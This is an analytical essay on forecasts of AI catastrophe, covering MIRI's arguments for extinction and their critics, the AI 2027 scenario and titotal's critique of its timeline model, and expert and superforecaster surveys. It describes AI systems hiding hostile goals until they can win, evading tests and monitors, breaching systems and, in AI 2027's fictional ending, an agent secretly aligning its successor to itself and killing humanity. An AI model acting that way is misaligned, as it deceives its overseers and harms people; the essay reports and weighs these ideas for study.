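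Some critics have suggested that machines would keep people as trading partners. The law of comparative advantage shows that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone less able. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking the other's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to a superintelligence, but the land and energy supporting that person would be worth $50 a day if used for computing. The superintelligence would gain more by taking the land and energy. MIRI's example is horses, which people replaced once they had cars.

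Another hope is that a superintelligence would have enough resources to leave some for people. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving that light alone. In the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A small amount of care might also be the wrong kind, as in the simplest version of their Mink example, where an AI wants people to exist and keeps them in cages.

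This argument assumes that training produces something close to a random goal. segyges objects that arguments based on the number of bad possibilities would also show that a phone's autocorrect cannot work. There are 11,881,376 strings of five letters, and nearly all are wrong for any particular gap in a sentence. Autocorrect still works because its makers designed it to search for likely words rather than pick strings at random.

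Training is also a search for particular behavior, so the number of bad goals does not matter much if the search is accurate. MIRI has to answer that the search is accurate only for behavior people can check, not for the goals that produce it. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first. Anyone who thinks developers can shape goals well enough has no reason to expect a bad result just because most possible goals are bad.

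### Gaining the means

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how it would do so. They compare people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week.

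MIRI concedes that such scientists would not make two hundred years of progress in everything, because experiments take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. But they could plan more carefully, run more simulations and work with very small machines or microorganisms, which reproduce quickly. They could also try several plans at once, and only one would have to succeed.

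Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat people but is less convinced that it would choose to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists several of their claims. These include that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict limits apply to the speed of AI progress, and that people can control AI well enough even if its goals are wrong. The AI Futures Project disputes all three.

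The economic evidence so far favors Narayanan and Kapoor, because productivity in the United States has stayed close to its recent levels. However, a takeover would not require AI to spread through the whole economy. A few AI companies handing over much of their own research and computing to AI might be enough, and these companies have adopted AI much faster than other businesses. Alexander thinks companies will give AI control of factories and other resources because it is profitable, so AI would not need the elaborate hacking in the Sable story.

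The break-ins of 2026 show that AI can already enter some real systems without permission, but not that it could hold power against people trying to take it back.

### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI could kill everyone, when people can still change its goals, and the time after, when any method for keeping it safe must already work. They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can neither test where it has to work nor bring back for repair. They add that a superintelligence would look for weaknesses in its restraints, as an attacker does with a computer system.

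Barnett and colleagues see no reason for such a sharp line. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it cannot take over the world. AI systems could spend a long time between those two levels of power while people notice and correct their faults. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far easier to control because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without first finding a general solution.

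In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who also considers AI dangerous, makes a related criticism. Sable becomes much more intelligent through an invented technique called parallel scaling, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares added to justify a sudden jump. He argues that if they consider such a jump likely, they should have defended it at greater length, because it is their main disagreement with more moderate researchers. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, another critical review, finds that they still seem to reason from their older picture of a sudden takeoff, despite trying to adopt a broader one.

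Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress would not help much. They argue by analogy that if people tried to enslave dragons, the speed at which the dragons grew up would matter little, because the adult dragons would still roast the people. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

Even if AI improves gradually, there must be a first time when it could defeat people if it tried. MIRI argues that an AI with bad goals would behave well until then, because hiding those goals is an obvious strategy. Tests run while it cannot win would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it could.

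Gradual progress does make each step smaller. A rope that has held 100 kilograms will probably hold 101, though the test is much weaker evidence that it will hold 1,000. If dangerous behavior also grows gradually, people will see signs of it in time. The comparison with a rope fails if an AI behaves well only because it is weak, since such an AI may show no signs of danger until it is strong enough to act differently.

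Claude's sandbox violations fell steeply from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, which is good evidence that developers can correct behavior they can see. But the newer model's output more often includes suspicions that it is being tested, so its behavior elsewhere remains uncertain, which is the situation MIRI describes.

### Checking the forecast before the event

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable because it allows an AI to behave well for years and then kill everyone. They ask for falsifiable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, not for proof in the form of a hostile superintelligence, and complain that the two have always found new evidence compatible with their theory. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues more broadly that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's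 book offers thought experiments instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares were confident in their forecast before most of their evidence existed. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a MIRI strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022, writing that humanity obviously would not solve the problem of controlling AI. The incidents in the appendix happened later, so they can support his conclusion but could not have led him to it.

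Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain on their website that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for a detailed timetable. But a theory that predicts an ice cube will melt also predicts that it will be smaller after one minute. A theory of unintended goals should likewise predict something about the years before a superintelligence, even if it cannot predict every incident.

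The six cases in the appendix show that the authors think bad behavior supports their theory. If it does, good behavior must count against the theory to some extent. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50 percent chance of being true. They expect serious misbehavior in a certain test with 90 percent probability if the theory is true and 60 percent if it is false. Seeing the misbehavior should raise their confidence in the theory to 60 percent, and not seeing it should lower their confidence to 20 percent.

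Researchers could test the first premise by training a model toward a stated goal, giving it unfamiliar powers and situations, and writing down beforehand what each side expects. The full forecast is much harder to test because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. It would be refuted if people built a superintelligence with current methods and survived.

*The title is reasonable*, a defense of the book, answers the charge of overconfidence by asking why more hopeful researchers do not also call the gamble unacceptable. Quirk agrees that people should not build a superintelligence, whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 percent. This may be a good argument against building one, but it doesn't make the forecast of extinction more likely to be right.

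### If nothing useful could be known

MIRI concedes that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", but denies that this is a reason for optimism. It argues that not knowing the details does not make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery player does not have even odds because the only results are winning and losing.

That is correct, but the lottery forecast depends on knowing that most tickets lose. If strong unpredictability were true, nobody could know the equivalent about a superintelligence's possible goals, so the second premise would have no support. Neither would the third, because nobody could say what the machine would be able to do or whether people could resist it. The first premise might survive, since it concerns how developers train AI, but on its own it implies only that nobody chose the result.

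The forecast of extinction in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would then no longer hold, but no forecast of safety would replace it. Their weaker claim, that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine", would still stand, and Quirk finds it persuasive.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to this position than MIRI does, at least about the distant future. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write of what follows the period they describe, "We do not know." They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They expect to be better able to prepare for later stages as these come closer. This is sensible if change is slow, so their willingness to wait depends on a forecast that it will be.

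Under weak unpredictability, Yudkowsky and Soares could still forecast extinction, but perhaps with much less confidence. Suppose each of their four premises starts at 97.4 percent, which gives extinction a 90 percent chance. If someone then lowers only the second premise to 60 percent, because they think people know too little about possible minds to go higher, the chance of extinction falls to about 55 percent.

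## AI 2027: a scenario built on a curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025, five months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone in 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for extinction and did not offer the story of Sable as a prediction, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors tried to be as specific as they could. They call the scenario their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy". To estimate when the decisive stage would begin, they drew on a model that relies partly on a curve that, like von Foerster's, goes to infinity at a definite date.

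### A story written one period at a time

Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on trends in computing and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong, but he correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step in writing, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

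AI 2027 calls its forecasting task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war that starts in 2027. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile because armies learn from rehearsing wars they cannot predict, and because concrete forecasts let people check years later who was right.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

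| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
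| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

Superintelligence follows in December 2027. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI research does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

AI 2027 also expects the intelligence explosion in its story to run into limits. If the cost of training a certain kind of model has been halving every year, a sudden multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days. The scenario's guess is that the cost might then halve five to ten more times over a few weeks or months before leveling off.

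### Two endings and one vote

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a single joint successor, which fills much of the world with robot factories. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons because it finds people too much of an obstacle, and drones hunt down the survivors.

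In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that copies of Agent-4 use to share memories, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They go back to an older model and train a new one, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Its goals are still wrong, but people can see what it is planning, and they use what they learn from it to train a successor with the right goals.

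The authors wrote the fatal ending first because it seemed the most plausible. The other ending was harder to write, according to a note from the AI Futures Project, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They recommend neither ending and hope that nothing like the scenario happens. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for a deal between the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

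The scenario would switch endings if two committee members changed their votes. AI 2027 treats the outcome as hard to predict, since it depends on a close political decision and on whether a few months of safety research succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, forecast that nearly every path ends in extinction once someone builds a superintelligence.

### How sure the authors were

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. The forecast for the first two years mostly extends straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and each gain affects the next. AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

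At the vote in October 2027, AI 2027 warns that its forecast again becomes more uncertain, because the AI Futures Project is now guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best people in most fields. The group compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It still described a specific strategy, because it thought that saying only that the AI would find some way to win would lose much of the project's value.

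*AI 2027* treats the future as unpredictable only in the weak sense. It marks two points in its timeline at which readers should trust the story less, but it never suggests that nothing useful can be known about the later years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August interview, co-author Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, while knowing that vaguer statements are more likely to be true.

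Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction of when human-level AI would arrive. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and no later year more than 10 percent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the odds are still four to one against it.

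### Adding up shorter and shorter doublings

The scenario's first major milestone is the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times faster, and is efficient enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5 percent of the company's computing power.

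The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extrapolates the growth of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and faster from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the best public AI system of March 2025, which succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months.

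They then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, or about 250 hours. Lifland chose ten years, or 20,000 hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Getting from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes 10 doublings, and getting to 20,000 hours takes a little over 16. If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's target after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, in 2031.

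Lifland gave that steady pace a 45 percent chance. He gave another 45 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the last 10 percent to one on which each takes longer. Jurkovic's weights were similar. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for all the doublings is

S = 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + …

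Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so

S − 0.9S = 4.5

and S is 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Written as a formula, with t in months from March 2025, the horizon is

H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

This has the same form as von Foerster's equation for population, with an exponent of 6.58 instead of 0.99.

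The time to infinity is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The date depends heavily on both numbers, and Lifland and Jurkovic thought the first doubling could reasonably take anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months.

| First doubling | Each takes 5% less time | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 50 months | 25 months | 12.5 months |
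| 4.5 months | 90 months | 45 months | 22.5 months |
| 9 months | 180 months | 90 months | 45 months |

The target matters much less. On the accelerating curve with the central values, AI reaches Jurkovic's target of 250 hours after 29 months and Lifland's target of 20,000 hours, which is 80 times as long, after 37 months.

The full model runs thousands of simulations with values drawn at random. It adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they have released. It also includes AI speeding up research along the way, even on the "steady" curve. The median date was 2027 for both forecasters.

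Lifland put more weight on a second model, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as working in huge codebases or without clear feedback. Its median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a group of professional forecasters. Allowing for factors outside the models moved Lifland's date to 2030, Jurkovic's to 2028 and the group's to 2033.

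### titotal's critique

titotal, the blogger who had played Stockfish without its queen, is also a computational physicist. In June 2025 titotal went through the equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. The horizon could begin at a nanosecond and the target could be a trillion years, and superhuman coders would still arrive before the end of 2029.

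A Reddit user had tried something similar, cutting the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The dates moved so little because the curve accelerates. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady pace but delay Lifland's target by only eight months on this curve.

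titotal's other main objection to the curve was that its authors had little evidence for it. They had picked the figure of 10 percent without explaining why, and although they varied most other values in their simulations, they kept that one fixed. METR's graph had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable constants, and both matched the past almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

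titotal also ran the model backward, as von Foerster had done with his. It gave a research multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. Since 1 means research without AI, this would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The graph that the group had shared most widely, which seemed to show new AI models landing on the predicted curve, turned out not to come from the model at all. Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model's results.

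The built-in infinity explains much of the simpler model's early date, but less of the second model's. The second model starts counting doublings after AI has already made most of the required progress, so the shape of the curve has little effect. titotal found that the assumed speed-up of research mattered more there, since removing it made Lifland's median four years later. Most of the remaining time came from the forecasters' estimates of how long each gap would take to close. titotal thought relying on these estimates was worse, because nobody can check guesses about a technology that does not exist.

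### The authors' reply

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and answered at length in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The backward result came from a bug. The model should have started with AI making research 10 percent faster and ended with it 750 percent faster, with a research speed multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code averaged the wrong quantities and used 3.06 instead. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by about nine months.

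They replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get faster as AI improves, they must have been slower when AI was worse. This answer is sound, since the test changed the starting horizon but not the doubling time that depends on it. With each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last, AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and its horizon would take 163 years to reach infinity.

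The reply gives less support for the choice of 10 percent. The authors defended an accelerating curve in general, and one of their two arguments was that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than from one minute to two. titotal had doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

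The other argument is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If people can build such AI with a finite amount of computing, the curve has to reach infinity at some point. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called such curves "unphysical", but an infinite horizon doesn't require infinite ability. Suppose someone rates a cyclist by the longest race in which she can beat a good runner. Once she is faster at every distance, her rating is infinite, though her speed is ordinary. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean only that comparison with people was no longer a useful measure of AI.

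That makes the infinity defensible, but it does not show that the approach to it begins now. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end. When Lifland estimated from his own coding experience how much easier each doubling should get, his estimates suggested that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He kept its form because he had no better one that was equally simple, but he changed the typical reduction in time from one doubling to the next from 10 percent to 8. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve then reaches infinity after 56 months instead of 45.

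The authors also argued against ignoring a forecast this weak. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the next few decades, and ignoring AI means assuming it will change little. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and the authors agreed, adding that such plans have to cover the possibility that AI arrives soon.

### Later, then earlier

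With Lifland's values, the simpler model originally gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder. Correcting all the faults that titotal and another critic had found moved that date to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

The group then replaced both models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

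The dates soon moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about seven months if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

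By the middle of 2026, the AI Futures Project's timelines were "slightly shorter" again, and the group was somewhat more confident in them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It extends the trend in how much AI speeds up coding to the speed-up expected from full automation, a little under 32 times.

The forecasts moved later in 2025 mostly because the forecasters repaired and rebuilt their models, and moved earlier in 2026 mostly because they saw AI improve. A forecast that moves by more than two years because of faults in its model should have wide margins, and this one had them from the start. In April 2025, Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

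### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

People can now check several of the scenario's numbers for 2026. It gave OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for the year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. The growth rates in the same article imply about $33 billion for the first nine months, so the scenario's figure was too low.

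*AI 2027* greatly overestimated the computing power that training would take. Its Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶, less than a fortieth as many. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that is right, AI that speeds up work on algorithms would speed up overall progress by more than the scenario assumes.

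The scenario's predictions about China have had mixed results. In the scenario, China's leading company is about six months behind in mid-2026, and the government starts to bring the country's AI research together at a site with enough power for the world's largest computing cluster. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public models in December. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers had only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

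AI's abilities have also developed in a different order from the one *AI 2027* predicted. None of its entries for 2026 mentions famous open problems in mathematics, which AI has since solved in large numbers. It predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would have stopped by late 2025. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

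In the scenario, people can no longer read AI's reasoning from March 2027, when OpenBrain's models stop writing their thoughts as text. *AI 2027* says that if AI kept reasoning in honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The real trend is toward the less optimistic version. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

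### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The rest of the scenario depends on the progress multiplier, which is projected to be 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 by the end of the year, before Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing how fast the same company would have advanced without AI. The available evidence is two companies' accounts and one outside analysis, which conflict.

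OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, double the 23 percent in March, according to the company's November report. The October rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

On the accelerating curve worked out above, AI should have been completing nine-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by October 2026. Even at a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would have been nearly five hours. OpenAI's agents fell well short of both, but the comparison is rough because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas OpenAI's came from researchers' daily work. That difference was one reason Lifland set his target horizon as high as ten years.

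The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. METR used figures OpenAI had published for its own models to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

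This does not amount to a multiplier of 7. The figures cover one company and show that its models improved faster, but not why. Human researchers might have found better methods that year even without AI's help. OpenAI's own post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, said AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests the company did not think the avalanche had begun.

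Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Either the company's view changed within weeks or he was using the term for a contribution too small to change the index's rate of growth.

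Both companies could be right about themselves. If AI makes coding ten times faster but researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, progress will hardly speed up. *AI 2027* allows for this, since even 50,000 superhuman coders working at 30 times human speed give OpenBrain a progress multiplier of only 4. But a multiplier of 2 should already be visible in a company's own records, and Google DeepMind looked for one without finding it.

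"AI 2027" puts the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, three months from now, and has AI surpass human researchers that August. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its agents still fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to serve its models. If no company has a superhuman coder by the spring, the scenario will have missed its first major date. The forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-authors will hardly change, though, because his median was already more than a year later than the scenario's date.

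## Asking experts and superforecasters for the probability of catastrophe

Kokotajlo and his co-authors worked out a single future in detail. Survey researchers instead ask many people for one number, such as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, without requiring them to explain how it would happen. By Nielsen's standard, anyone who answers has rejected strong unpredictability, because they consider some futures more likely than others. It is harder to tell whether they have good grounds for the number, since nobody can check it for decades.

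### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects related to existential risk, about 30 of them on AI. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts by arguing in teams, and each team summarized the arguments on both sides. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

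The participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and of an extinction, in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median estimates for each group.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
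| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups' estimates were far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose forecast assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.

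Skeptical teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to seek them out. Worried teams answered that an AI could use engineered diseases and might need to succeed only once. Most of the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' extinction forecasts, however, came from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts.

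Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling on the assumption that participants were methodically weighing clues about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. That fits the explanation, but a very low forecast for 2100 carries as little risk of embarrassment as a very high one.

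The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this fails for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. Researchers have tried three ways around this problem.

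In reciprocal scoring, participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Those whose predictions come closest score best. The hope is that if the others are thinking carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully too. The 2022 tournament used this method for every question about the years after 2030.

Its weakness is that the score doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose the real chance of some disaster is 10 percent, but everyone else believes it is 1 percent. A participant who works out the right answer and expects others to have done the same will score worse than one who knows what people usually say.

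The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for superforecasters as a whole. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. High scores don't show good judgment about the distant future, because they measured how well people predicted other participants' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' answers equally well.

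Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to correct how it reported one question. Panelists had predicted how the panel would later vote, but the institute had presented their answers as probabilities of the event itself. The two can be very different, because someone who is certain that an event won't happen may still expect 30 percent of the panel to say that it did.

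A second method is to ask conditional questions. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their figure from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent.

The two groups seem to have disagreed more about how dangerous general AI would be than about whether it would arrive by 2070. If nearly all the danger comes from futures in which it arrives by then, dividing the first figure by the second gives the implied chance of its arrival, which is about 23 percent for superforecasters and 33 percent for experts. The experts therefore thought general AI about one and a half times as likely and six times as dangerous if it came, which together account for the whole gap of about nine times. This is only a rough guide, because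 group medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities would, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. It also doesn't show causation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasters who might correctly say that the economy will probably be weak if the Democrats win an election. Voters may have chosen the Democrats because the economy was already weak, so the forecast doesn't show that electing them would harm the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying how well AI systems distinguish conditional questions from causal ones by having them forecast Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the real world.

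The remaining method is to score people on short-term questions and give more weight to the long-term forecasts of those who do well. This assumes that short-term and long-term forecasting require the same skill, and the tournament's organizers have begun to test that assumption.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of the tournament's 172. Four were about progress in AI, which both groups underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

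| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

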